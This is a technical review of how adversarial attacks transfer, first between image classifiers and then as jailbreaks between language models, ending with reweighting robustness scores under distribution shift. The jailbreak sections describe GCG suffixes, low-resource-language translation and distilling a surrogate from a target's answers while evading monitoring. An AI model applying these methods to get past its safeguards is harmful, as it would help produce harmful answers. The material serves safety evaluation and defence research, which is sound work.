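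A harder test used ChexNet, a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, as the surrogate. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs whose label changed when the perturbation was capped at 10. The ImageNet surrogate in the last column is ResNet-152.

| Target | Gaussian noise | X-rays, X-ray surrogate | Comics, X-ray surrogate | Paintings, X-ray surrogate | Paintings, ImageNet surrogate |
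|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 23.6 | 40.8 | 48.5 | 47.1 | 85.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 18.1 | 22.0 | 33.7 | 31.5 | not reported |
| DenseNet-121 | 17.1 | 20.5 | 31.8 | 29.0 | 75.2 |

When both the images and the surrogate came from medicine, the attack lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points more than noise did on VGG-19, but by less than 4 points more on the other two networks. On ResNet-50, for example, accuracy fell to 67.7%, compared with 70.7% under noise.

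The last two columns use the same paintings and differ only in the surrogate. Replacing the X-ray classifier with an ImageNet one raised the fooling rate on DenseNet-121 from 29.0% to 75.2%. The two surrogates also have different architectures, but that should have favoured the X-ray classifier, ChexNet, because it is also a DenseNet-121.

The source images have a smaller effect. With the X-ray surrogate, replacing X-rays with comics raised the rate on DenseNet-121 by 11 points. Naseer and colleagues note that X-rays have little texture, which ImageNet classifiers rely on heavily. The X-ray collection was also the smallest, with about 10,000 images, compared with 50,000 comics and 80,000 paintings, so the increase could come from the content of the images, their number, or both.

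Even the X-ray surrogate may have been trained partly on ImageNet, since developers of medical classifiers often start from ImageNet weights and continue training on scans. The paper describes ChexNet as a DenseNet-121 trained to diagnose pneumonia but doesn't mention its starting weights. If those weights came from ImageNet, the surrogate probably kept some features that the targets also use, and even the small gains over noise would overstate transfer between unrelated domains.

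If ChexNet started from ImageNet weights, the target most closely related to it would be the ImageNet DenseNet-121, yet the attack's gain over noise was smallest on that target, at 3.5 points. Any inherited features therefore helped very little, at least with this cap. Repeating the experiment with an X-ray classifier trained from random weights would settle whether they helped at all.

The paper's conclusion reports rates of about 88% for X-rays and 72% for comics, again without access to the target's data. Both rates require a cap of 32, at which Gaussian noise alone changed 61% of VGG-19's labels and 40% of DenseNet-121's.

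### From ImageNet to other domains

Real attackers are more likely to face the opposite situation, because ImageNet and many classifiers trained on it are free to download, while a company's specialised model and data are private. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) used ImageNet images and a surrogate trained on ImageNet to attack classifiers in seven other domains. Four of these, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN (a collection of house numbers), have broad categories. The other three require fine distinctions between species of bird, models of car and types of aircraft. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale.

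Their generator has the same architecture as the one from 2019, but a different loss. A classifier's final scores refer to ImageNet classes, which mean nothing to a model that distinguishes aircraft. Earlier layers detect more general patterns. The new generator therefore tries to make the surrogate's features at one intermediate layer $L$ as different as possible for the perturbed image $x'$ and the original $x$:

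$$\min_{G}\; \cos\left(f^{L}(x'),\, f^{L}(x)\right)$$

The attack also has two variants. The first randomly changes the mean and standard deviation of the pixel values during training, because these differ between datasets. For example, the standard deviation of ImageNet's pixels is about twice that of SVHN's. The second averages the surrogate's feature maps and uses the result to weight the loss, so that a few maps specific to ImageNet have less influence.

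They compared their attack with five others, including Naseer and colleagues' generator, by measuring the accuracy that remained after each. The best variants outperformed earlier methods by up to 7.71% on average in the broad domains and 25.91% in the fine-grained ones.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *CDTA*, also used ImageNet as the source domain, but they built a new surrogate. They trained it without labels by contrastive learning, in which the network receives two randomly altered copies of a picture and learns to give them similar outputs. They changed the standard procedure by leaving out alterations that strongly affect colour, such as conversion to greyscale, and by filtering out fine detail before each picture reached the network. The attack then adjusts each target image over 30 steps to push the surrogate's features, at three intermediate depths and at the output, away from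 those of the original image.

They tested it on comic books, birds, food and flowers, with four network architectures for each. All 16 target models were trained from scratch, without ImageNet weights. The perturbation cap was 16, and each test used 500 images and six repetitions. The table gives the average percentage of successful attacks on each dataset. MI-FGSM is a standard attack that follows the gradient with momentum, run here on an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50.

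| Attack | Comics | Birds | Food | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 35.2 | 18.3 | 44.7 | 16.8 |
| Beyond ImageNet, random normalisation | 61.8 | 42.5 | 82.7 | 17.8 |
| Beyond ImageNet, attention | 67.6 | 41.3 | 83.5 | 19.0 |
| Generator of Naseer and colleagues | 74.4 | 57.4 | 88.5 | 21.3 |
| CDTA | 83.8 | 81.6 | 94.2 | 27.8 |

CDTA beat the best earlier attack by an average of 11.45 points. The older generator also beat both variants of Beyond ImageNet Attack on all four datasets, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues had found. The two studies used different datasets, caps and target models, any of which could explain the reversal. For example, Zhang's fine-grained classifiers may have started from ImageNet weights, as such models often do. An attack on an ImageNet model's intermediate features would then have had an advantage that disappeared against targets trained from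 scratch.

Success rates differ more between domains than between most attacks. CDTA succeeded on 94.2% of food pictures, 83.8% of comics and only 27.8% of flowers. An attacker or defender couldn't have predicted these rates from how much each dataset looks like ImageNet. ImageNet contains many birds and dishes but few flowers, which could account for the gap between food and flowers but not for the high rate on comics, which look very different from ImageNet's photographs.

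Li and colleagues also ran their attack with three surrogates trained on ImageNet in different ways. On comics, the average success rate was 67% with an ordinary classifier, 26% with a network trained by standard contrastive learning, and 84% with their modified version of contrastive learning. The three ranked in the same order on all 16 targets. Removing labels from the training therefore made the attack much worse on its own, and the benefit came from the modified version's changes to colour and fine detail.

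The study reports no results for random noise, but the weakest surrogate's success rate can serve as a rough substitute. On flowers, that rate was only 7%, so noise probably accounts for little of CDTA's 27.8%. On food, it was 41%, so a good part of CDTA's 94.2% may be due to classifiers that almost any perturbation would fool.

Wang and colleagues' February 2026 review still cites CDTA as an example of a cross-domain attack designed for realistic limits on the attacker's knowledge. But they didn't test any attacks across domains, so their benchmark doesn't show whether a newer method does better than CDTA.

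### Targeted attacks without shared labels

An untargeted attack on a classifier with 1,000 classes can succeed in 999 ways. A targeted attack can succeed in only one, and the surrogate and target have to agree on which images belong to the chosen class. Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, expressed this as an upper bound on failure:

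$$E_{\text{target}} \leq E_{\text{surrogate}} + D + \Omega$$

Each $E$ is the share of perturbed images that the model does not assign to the chosen class. $D$ is the largest share of these images on which any two accurate classifiers for the task disagree, and $\Omega$ is a small correction for estimating the errors from a sample. The bound holds because, whenever the target doesn't give the chosen label, either the surrogate also doesn't give it or the two models disagree. With a surrogate error of 5% and a disagreement of 30%, the attack fails on the target at most 35% of the time, ignoring $\Omega$. With a disagreement of 90%, the bound is 95% and guarantees almost nothing. An untargeted attack can succeed on both models even if they give different wrong labels.

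Zhao and colleagues used the bound to design an attack. They train a generator against two surrogate models, which learn at the same time to disagree as much as possible on the perturbed images but stay accurate on ordinary ones. An attack that still works on both should depend less on the peculiarities of either. Two networks can only approximate the largest disagreement among all accurate classifiers, so the bound doesn't guarantee success in practice. When Wang and colleagues re-ran the method on ImageNet, it made VGG-16 output the chosen label on 89.2% of images and the vision transformer ViT do so on 32.5%.

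The bound assumes that both models use the same list of labels. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer ...?* (2021). They ran ordinary images from the attacker's own classes through the target model and recorded the labels it assigned. For example, a model that has a class for spiders but none for insects will label many insects as spiders. The attacker can then use "insect" as a proxy for "spider", perturbing an image until the surrogate's features for it resemble those of an insect. The attack succeeds if the target labels the perturbed image "spider". The attacker needs some access to the target beforehand, but sends it no perturbed images until the attack itself.

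The researchers grouped ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones, then trained surrogate models on 15 of them and target models on the other 15. The attack used two surrogates at once, with a cap of 16. In the easier test, the two halves contained related concepts, such as house cats in one and big cats in the other. In the harder test, all the dogs were in the surrogates' training classes and all the cats were in the targets'.

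In the easier test, 7 of the 11 pairs had average success rates of at least 25%. Using small vehicles as the proxy for large ones worked 65.3% of the time, averaged over six target architectures. With boats as the proxy for the same target class, the success rate was 2.1%, even though the attack made the target model err on 59.9% of images. In the harder test, the best pair used "train" as the proxy for "large vehicle" and succeeded 44.8% of the time. A spaniel worked as the proxy for a house cat 22.5% of the time.

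All of these figures come from an attack on the surrogates' intermediate features. An attack on their final scores never exceeded an average success rate of 14% in the easier test. Final scores depend on boundaries between the surrogate's own classes, most of which don't exist in the target, whereas both models can use features such as scales or thin jointed legs. Success also depended heavily on the starting image. The feature attack got monkey images classified as "snake" 84% of the time, but clothing images only 32% of the time.

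In a third experiment, sharing a label made a considerable difference to targeted attacks but little to untargeted ones. The surrogates were trained on ImageNet and the targets on Places365, a scene dataset with 365 classes. Eight of the 20 pairs used a class found in both datasets, such as "shoe shop", and 12 used a related one, such as a mountain tent for "campsite". The average targeted success rate was 44% for the shared classes and 26% for the related ones, while the rate of errors of any kind was 89% and 84%, respectively.

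Success rates varied widely around both averages. "Barn" exists in both collections and had a success rate of 20.9%, while "tent" worked as a proxy for a campsite 59.5% of the time. The researchers also chose pairs of labels that seemed likely to correspond, so an attacker who needed one particular label would often do worse. The labels differed in these experiments, but both collections consisted of ordinary photographs, which are much closer to each other than to X-rays.

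Attackers do much better when they can also query the target while building the attack. In one example from the harder test, the transferred attack alone had a 24% success rate. With 1,000 queries per image, the rate rose to 81%, compared with 30% for a method that used the same number of queries without the transferred starting point.

### Budget, architecture and adversarial training

A larger budget raises the fooling rate, but it also raises the rate for noise. With X-rays and the X-ray surrogate, the attack of Naseer and colleagues had the following advantage over Gaussian noise, in percentage points:

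| Target | Cap of 10 | Cap of 16 | Cap of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 17.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 15.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 19.6 |

For the two networks that resisted the attack at a cap of 10, larger changes revealed some real transfer. On VGG-19, raising the cap from 16 to 32 made the pictures worse and increased the fooling rate from 62% to 88%, but the rate for noise rose just as much.

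Architecture can matter as much as the surrogate's training data. With paintings as source images and a cap of 10, the generator trained against VGG-16 fooled VGG-19 about twice as often as ResNet-152. Transfer also depends on direction. A generator trained against ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on 86.95% of photographs, while one trained against VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 on 47.90%. Plain noise changes VGG networks' predicted labels more often, so part of this difference probably comes from the target's sensitivity rather than from similarity between the models.

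Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, are harder to fool with attacks built on convolutional networks. In the 2026 benchmark, with a cap of 16, the 2019 generator fooled all four convolutional networks on at least 95.9% of images. Its rates on three transformers were 38.3% for ViT, 44.6% for PiT and 68.7% for Swin. OPS, an attack that averages over random changes to both the image and its perturbation, did much better against ViT, fooling it on 90.6% of images with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate.

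Adversarially training the target model also makes these attacks less successful. Naseer and colleagues trained generators against an ordinary Inception-v3, with a perturbation cap of 16, and tested them on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of Inception-ResNet-v2. The generators trained on paintings and on comics each fooled the ordinary version on 99.8% of images, but they fooled the adversarially trained version on 64.8% and 23.3%, respectively.

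Further training made the generator more effective against the ordinary model and less effective against the adversarially trained one. Slightly blurring its output had the opposite effect. For paintings, the rate rose to 75.9% on the adversarially trained model and fell to 97.6% on the ordinary one. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of model rely on different features, which fits the account of non-robust features in the previous section.

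The 2026 benchmark used a different adversarially trained model, on which the 2019 generator scored 42.1%. Most of that probably reflects the model's ordinary errors, because the benchmark includes photographs the model already got wrong. Even the weakest untargeted attack scored 38.4% on this model. Targeted attacks avoid this problem, since a model's ordinary errors rarely match the label the attacker chose. Nearly all targeted attacks scored below 1% on the same model. OPS was again the exception, scoring 60.9% untargeted and 45.2% targeted.

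### Attacks re-run under one protocol

Wang and colleagues collected more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with perturbations capped at 16. The surrogate was usually ResNet-50. The targets were eight ordinary classifiers, including ResNet-50, and five defences. Several newer attacks were weaker than older ones. VMI-FGSM, which steadies the gradient by sampling points near the image, averaged a 52.7% success rate. Two later methods, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%.

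The 2019 generator averaged 69.6%, and only one of the six other generator attacks in the benchmark did better, at 75.1%. The researchers attribute much of the field's apparent progress to unfair comparisons. Some papers left out strong earlier attacks, and others compared a method that transforms the input image only with methods that don't, even though transformations often help considerably.

OPS had the highest average of all the untargeted attacks, 91.2%. The best of the attacks that only modify how the gradient is computed averaged 77.5%. Wang and colleagues caution against comparing categories this way, partly because an attacker can combine methods. Many recent attacks also average the gradient over a large number of altered copies of each image, so some of their advantage comes from extra computation, which papers often don't report.

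Two details make older figures hard to compare with new ones. The standard software library for these experiments has replaced the weights of its ResNet classifiers with more robust ones, so "ResNet-50" may refer to different targets in a 2019 paper and a 2026 one. Many studies also test perturbed images with unrounded pixel values, while a real attacker usually has to save them as image files. Saving rounds a pixel value of 130.4 to 130, and JPEG compression alters the image further. The reviewers recommend saving the images before testing them.

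The review's rankings need careful reading. Its text names Everywhere Attack, which averaged 41.3%, as the best targeted method based on transforming the input, but its table gives a higher figure, 56.6%, for L2T, a method designed for untargeted attacks that the researchers included for reference.

The benchmark measures transfer between architectures, since its surrogates and ordinary targets all learned from ImageNet. Tests on commercial services come closer to what an attacker would face. Early examples were the 2016 experiments on classifiers hosted by Amazon, Google and Clarifai, and *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) later studied such services on a large scale. But as with Clarifai, outsiders usually don't know the training data, architecture or defences, so they can't tell why an attack works or fails. The company can also replace the model at any time without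 telling customers, so a success rate from 2022 may not apply to the current one.

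## Attack transfer between language models

An attack on an image can change a pixel by less than 1%, but text doesn't allow changes that small because language models read it as discrete tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Attackers therefore replace words, rephrase sentences, add strings of characters, or put a request into a story, a code or another language.

The changes an attacker can make to a text depend on the target. An attack on a classifier of product reviews has to preserve the review's meaning, because turning praise into complaint would change the correct label. A prompt used to attack a chatbot doesn't have to preserve any meaning, and it can be long and bizarre as long as the chatbot gives a harmful answer.

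For text, "domain" can mean the topic (books or kitchen appliances), the language, the category of harm or the task. Researchers also study transfer between generations of a chatbot, where the text stays the same and only the model changes. In all these cases, unaltered text is the natural baseline, much as random noise is for images. If a chatbot answers an undisguised harmful request, its answer to the disguised version is little evidence that the disguise had any effect.

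### Text classifiers

Earlier attacks on text classifiers often relied on sending inputs to the target and observing its labels. *Learn2Weight* (Datta, 2022) considered an attacker who instead alters texts from a similar domain and sends them to the target. The experiments used Amazon reviews from several product categories.

A classifier trained on book reviews labelled 88.0% of unaltered book reviews correctly. Its accuracy fell to between 64.6% and 74.5% on unaltered reviews from the other categories, and to between 39.5% and 42.1% on altered reviews from those categories. The change of topic alone therefore lowered accuracy by 13.5 to 23.4 percentage points, and the attack lowered it by a further 22.5 to 35.

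Without the unaltered reviews for comparison, a reader would have attributed the whole drop to the attack. The attack was still effective, because a classifier choosing between "positive" and "negative" would be right half the time by guessing. These results may not hold for domains that differ more than product categories do, since reviews of books and kitchen appliances share much of their vocabulary for praise and complaint.

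### The 2023 claim of universal attacks

In 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues claimed a much broader kind of transfer in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used a search called GCG, guided by the gradients of open models, to find strings of characters that made chatbots comply with harmful requests. Summarizing the results in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) report that prompts built on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude-1.

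Later research, including *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024), found transfer less general. In 2025, Lin, Han and colleagues traced many failures to the attack string's dependence on the surrogate model used. All the commercial models in the 2023 results are now several generations old, so those rates are no guide to current systems.

Cai and colleagues tested transfer from large models to small ones. They used three automated attack methods to generate 30,000 prompts against three large models, then sent the prompts to six small models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. They counted a prompt as transferable only if both the large model and the small one gave harmful answers. Transfer rates varied, but the small models' rates of unsafe answers to malicious and benign prompts were distinguishable.

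This difference is useful for defence. Cai and colleagues had a small model draft several answers to each prompt, and a guard classifier inspected the drafts before the prompt reached the large model. This method reduced the share of missed jailbreaks by an average of 32.4% compared with a guard that read only the prompt. The average reduction was 17.38% compared with a guard that read the large model's answer, but the standard deviation was 44.65%, so the drafts probably made detection worse in some tests.

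### Similar models and strong attacks

The mixed results leave open which pairs of models an attack will transfer between. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied this question in 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They published the work at a 2026 conference as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*.

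The researchers combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 attacks. Each model answered each attack ten times, and GPT-4o-mini scored every answer $s_j$ from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and helpful to the attacker). They used the ten scores in two ways:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} s_j \qquad\qquad \delta = \max_j\, s_j$$

The average, $\mu$, is the attack's strength, and the highest score, $\delta$, is its success. If nine answers score 0 and one scores 0.9, the strength is 0.09 but the success is 0.9. For nearly one in five prompts, the ten answers included both a 0 and a 1, so a test that samples one answer per prompt can easily miss a harmful one.

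To compare two models, Angell and colleagues used 10,000 ordinary instructions with no connection to harm. They took each model's representation of the last token of an instruction, four-fifths of the way through its layers. For every instruction, they then listed the 100 others whose representations were nearest. Let $G_A$ be the set of all pairs of an instruction and one of its neighbours in model A, and $G_B$ the same set for model B. The similarity of the models is

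$$m = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

Suppose that, for a typical instruction, 50 of the 100 neighbours appear on both lists. Together the lists contain 150 different instructions, so $m$ is 50/150, or 0.33. Two random lists would share about one neighbour, which gives 0.005. The researchers rarely saw values above 0.5, which require about 67 shared neighbours.

The measure depends only on which instructions are close together, so rotating all of a model's representations doesn't change it. This suits attacks written as text, which each model converts into its own representations. Gupta and colleagues showed that a rotation can defeat attacks added directly to a model's representations, so the measure would predict the transfer of those attacks poorly.

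Finally, Angell and colleagues checked whether an attack's strength on one model (the surrogate) predicted its success on another (the target). They counted an attack as successful if at least one of the target's ten answers scored 0.5 or more. They then computed an AUROC, here the probability that a random successful attack had been stronger on the surrogate than a random failed one. An AUROC of 0.5 would mean that strength on the surrogate does not help predict success on the target.

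Among these 20 models, the AUROC tended to be higher for more similar pairs. No very similar pair had a low value, so high similarity was enough for attack strength to carry over. Some dissimilar pairs also had high values, so high similarity wasn't necessary.

This result is weaker than the claim that attacks transfer easily between similar models. AUROC measures whether attacks rank in a similar order on two models, and the order can be the same even if one model is well defended and the other is poorly defended. If only ten of the 10,329 attacks worked on the target, and they were the ten strongest on the surrogate, the AUROC would be a perfect 1 even though 99.9% of the attacks failed.

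The researchers report 380 pairs, but they counted each pair once in each direction and averaged the two directions, which leaves 190 distinct values from only 20 models. Many of the models are closely related, such as the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3. Related models have similar representations, training data and safety training, and any of these could explain why the same attacks work on them.

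The correlation was much stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and Angell and colleagues suggest that it strengthens as models grow. But the study includes only six such models, which form 15 pairs, four of them within one family. A few pairs of models from the same family could account for most of that trend.

### Making two models more alike

To go beyond the correlation, the researchers made some surrogates more similar to their targets and measured transfer again. They did this by distillation, training each surrogate to imitate its target's answers to 52,000 ordinary instructions. They also added 5,120 examples of the surrogate's own refusals to harmful requests, to keep it from losing its safeguards. The target received no harmful requests during this process.

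They did this for three pairs of models from different families. Qwen-2.5 7B learned from Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.2 3B learned from Qwen-2.5 7B, and Qwen-2.5 14B learned from Gemma-2 27B. Similarity rose the most in the last pair, from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 to about 59 shared neighbours per hundred. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs.

For each pair, the researchers selected the attacks that were strong on the surrogate and averaged their success scores on the target. Unlike AUROC, this average uses the scores themselves, so it reflects how harmful the target's answers were. The average rose during distillation in all three pairs and at every cutoff they used to define a strong attack. New attacks built on the distilled surrogates also transferred better than those built on the original surrogates.

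The family explanation can't account for this, because the two models in each pair came from different developers. The experiment also matters for security, because a company that watches for harmful requests would see nothing suspicious while an attacker collected answers to ordinary ones. Distillation may also help explain the high 2023 rate on GPT-3.5, since Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared.

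But distillation also changes which attacks count as strong, because the researchers selected them again after training the surrogate. The added refusals may have taught the surrogate to resist weaker attacks, leaving only those that work on almost any model. The attacks' average success on the target would then rise even if the two models had become no more alike. A useful control would be to train the surrogate on its own refusals and a third model's answers, then measure transfer to the same target.

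Similarity also rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, but transfer didn't follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues attribute this to measuring similarity at only one layer. That is plausible, but it means the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase in transfer came from the similarity they measured. The experiment also covers only three pairs, with one training run each.

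The conference version presents transfer as a consequence of aligned representations "rather than a fragile byproduct of safety training". The two explanations are compatible. If two models represent a disguised request in a similar way, and their developers trained both to refuse only plain requests, both may fail to recognize the disguised one. Incomplete safety training would explain the failure, and shared representations would explain why both models have it.

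There is also some evidence that different kinds of jailbreak work the same way within a single model. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a direction in a model's internal activity from one class of jailbreaks and used it to make other classes less effective, even ones with very different wording. If many jailbreaks depend on one mechanism, and similar models share it, an attack's strength on one of them should predict its success on the others.

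### Four generations of Gemma

Developers and evaluators often need to know whether attacks transfer between an old model and its replacement. *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (Mitra, 2026) compares four generations of Google's open Gemma models, with 7, 9, 12 and 31 billion parameters. An automated search built attacks on each model, sorted them into 288 cells by strategy, text encoding and category of harm, and kept the highest-scoring attack in each cell. Mitra ran the search three times per model, then tested each finished collection on the other three models.

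The first version of the paper reported an attack success rate of 45.5% for Gemma 2, 68.7% for Gemma 3 and 33.9% for Gemma 4, with a p-value of 0.030 for the rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. These figures were wrong as measures of harm because they included every answer that wasn't a refusal, even harmless and irrelevant ones. The revised version counts only harmful answers.

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
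|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks not refused (%) | 59.4 | 45.5 | 68.7 | 33.9 |
| Attacks with a harmful answer (%) | 21.3 | 19.0 | 33.7 | 12.3 |

Angell and colleagues had warned about this mistake a year earlier. In their experiments, weaker judges often counted non-refusals as successful jailbreaks and so exaggerated transfer. In the first version of the Gemma paper, non-refusal rates were only 7 to 14 points lower when Mitra sent the models 400 plain harmful requests without searching for attacks. Most of the supposed successes therefore didn't depend on an attack.

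The correction left the order of the models unchanged, with Gemma 3 the worst and Gemma 4 the best. Gemma 3 also had a higher rate than Gemma 2 in each of the three runs, but if the two models were equally safe, that would happen by chance one time in eight. Mitra has withdrawn the p-value and now says the results suggest a rise that three runs can't confirm. Gemma 2's rate varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points.

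Even if the rise is real, its cause is unclear. Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images, and Mitra suggests that this change disrupted its safety training for text. Gemma 4 also accepts images and has the lowest rate, so image input alone doesn't make a model less safe. Mitra also mentions changes in the training data or safety training as possible causes. Each generation is also larger than the last, and a more capable model may give more harmful answers when it complies.

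The corrected rates depend more heavily on the judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Mitra had a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama check 52 of the judge's decisions. The two models agreed 96.2% of the time on whether an answer was a refusal, but their agreement on whether it was harmful was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first version was fairly reliable but measured the wrong thing. The revised version fixes that, but it relies on a judge that the larger model often contradicts on harmfulness.

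### Harm categories and languages

Gemma's overall rates hide large differences between categories of harm. Cybercrime attacks produced the most harmful answers in the first three generations but almost none in Gemma 4. Misinformation attacks still worked 52.8% of the time in Gemma 4, even though the overall rate had fallen from 33.7% to 12.3%.

Estimates for single categories are also less stable. In the first version, Gemma 4's non-refusal rate for cybercrime was 2.8%, 50.0% and 91.7% in three runs that differed only in the random numbers that guided the search. The judge is another source of error. In the 52-answer check, it rated every copyright answer harmful, while the larger model rated only half of them so.

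The first version also compared which cells succeeded when Mitra sent Gemma 3 the collections built on the other models. For any two collections, between 66% and 75% of the cells that succeeded in either one succeeded in both. Success here again meant any answer that wasn't a refusal, so the overlap may only show which categories of plain request Gemma 3 was willing to answer, rather than that certain attacks transfer well.

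Translation can itself be an attack. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data to get them past the model's safeguards. This works because the model's safety training fails to carry over to the new language. Whether a jailbreak built in English still works after translation is a separate question, which Angell and colleagues don't answer because they combine all 33 strategies into one AUROC for each pair of models.

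### Old attacks on new models

Sending an old collection of attacks to a new model is a frozen evaluation, since the inputs and the judge stay the same. In the revised Gemma study, 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks built on one generation produced harmful answers from another. Gemma 4 had the lowest rates, at 1.4% to 2.8%. The first version reported higher rates, 14% to 18% for Gemma 4 and 44% to 46% for Gemma 3, again because it counted all non-refusals.

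A new model may still have the old one's weaknesses even if old attacks succeed against it only 2% of the time. Gemma 3 was the least safe of the four models when the search built attacks on it directly, with a success rate of 33.7%, yet no collection from another generation succeeded more than 7.9% of the time. Testing it only with old attacks would have underestimated the success rate of direct attacks by a factor of at least four. Against Gemma 4, new attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time, between four and nine times as often as old ones.

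The rates were also low when Mitra sent newer attacks to older models. Attacks built on Gemma 4 rarely worked well on its less safe predecessors, which suggests that old attacks did not fail only because newer models were safer. Most of these attacks seem to exploit weaknesses specific to the model they were built on, much like Nakkiran's image perturbations that fooled one network and almost no others.

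The way the attacks were selected contributes to this. The search kept whatever scored highest on the old model, including attacks that the judge had scored too high. Some of these attacks would score lower on any new test, even if the new model were exactly as safe as the old one. Developers may also train a new model on published attacks, which lowers the replay rate without necessarily protecting the model against new ones.

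Mitra's replay rates can also understate transfer because they are shares of the whole collection, including attacks that never worked on the original model. If 20 of 100 attacks work on the old model and 5 work on the new one, the replay rate is 5%, but up to 25% of the attacks that worked on the old model may have transferred. Cai and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by requiring success on both models.

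Each Gemma model also answered at temperature 0, the least random setting. A real attacker can ask the same question repeatedly at a higher temperature. In Angell and colleagues' experiments at temperature 0.6, ten answers to one prompt often ranged from harmless to fully harmful. A replay test that records a single answer will miss some attacks that would work on a later try.

Running a new search on each generation, with the same number of attempts and the same judge, gives a fairer comparison. Mitra's study did this, and its figures of 33.7% and 12.3% are better evidence than any of its replay rates that Gemma 4 is safer than Gemma 3. Both figures still come from one automated search on one family of models, and a different kind of attack could reverse the order. Replay is more useful for finding old faults that a developer hasn't repaired, because a single old attack that still works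 is enough to reveal a fault.

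## Robustness scores when the input distribution changes

An unchanged model can fail more often than it did in testing because people now send it different inputs. This difference between the test data and the data the model later receives is called distribution shift. In some cases, the old results are enough to calculate the new failure rate.

### When a fixed test still estimates risk

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an input $x$ in the test and $q(x)$ its probability in deployment. Let $L(x)$ be 1 if the model fails on $x$ and 0 if it doesn't (or the probability of failure, if the model's answers vary). The test estimates the average of $L$ under $p$, but the operator needs the average under $q$. If $p$ and $q$ are identical and $L$ has not changed, the two averages are equal. If $p$ and $q$ differ, the operator can multiply and divide each term by $p(x)$:

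$$R_q = \sum_x q(x)\,L(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,L(x)$$

The ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ is the importance weight. If a kind of message is five times as common in deployment as in the test, each test result for it counts five times. The weighted average of the old results is an estimate of the new failure rate.

Reweighting the test results only works if the test includes every kind of input that occurs in deployment. For any missing input, $p(x)$ is zero and the weight is undefined. The operator also has to know the weights, and $L$ has to stay the same, which means the same model, configuration, judge and definition of failure.

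Nobody knows the probability of each individual message, so in practice an evaluator would weight groups of messages. This works only if the failure rate within each group also stays the same. For example, if the share of Spanish messages doubles, the evaluator can double the weight of the Spanish test results. But if Spanish-speaking customers have also started to paste in long documents, the old Spanish failure rate may no longer apply.

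Suppose a test has 1,000 messages from two groups of customers:

| Group | Share of test | Share of deployment | Weight | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 1% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 5 | 20% |

The failure rate on the test is 2.9% ($0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 20\%$). In deployment it is 10.5%, more than three times as high, although the failure rate within each group is unchanged. Reweighting the test results to match the deployment mix gives the correct figure ($0.5 \times 1\% + 0.5 \times 20\%$).

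The estimate is less precise, however, because half of it now depends on only 100 messages. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of message $i$. The formula gives 360, or 36% of the original 1,000 messages. That is too high for this example, because the formula doesn't account for where the failures occur, and failures vary most in the group with the large weight. The standard error of the reweighted estimate is about 2 percentage points, roughly the same as for an estimate from 230 new messages drawn from deployment.

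An operator who doesn't know which groups fail more often can still put a limit on the change. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give the classical form of this guarantee, which bounds the change in accuracy by a distance between the two distributions. With the total variation distance, it is

$$|R_q - R_p| \leq \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |q(x) - p(x)|$$

In the example, each group's share changes by 40 percentage points, so the distance is 0.4 and the failure rate could change by up to 40 points. It actually changes by 7.6 points. The bound is much larger because it must also hold for a model that never fails with group A and always fails with group B. In the example, the two failure rates are only 19 points apart, and 40% of 19 is 7.6. After a test result of 2.9%, the bound guarantees only that the failure rate in deployment is at most 42.9%, which is useless as a safety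 assurance.

### Missing groups and attackers

Suppose deployment also includes a group C, which the test left out. If C sends 5% of the messages and A and B split the rest equally, A and B contribute 10.0 points to the failure rate and C contributes between 0 and 5, so the total is between 10% and 15%. If C sends 30% of the messages, the range is 7% to 37%. Testing more messages from A and B would not narrow these ranges. The evaluator has to collect messages from C or assume that C resembles one of the other groups.

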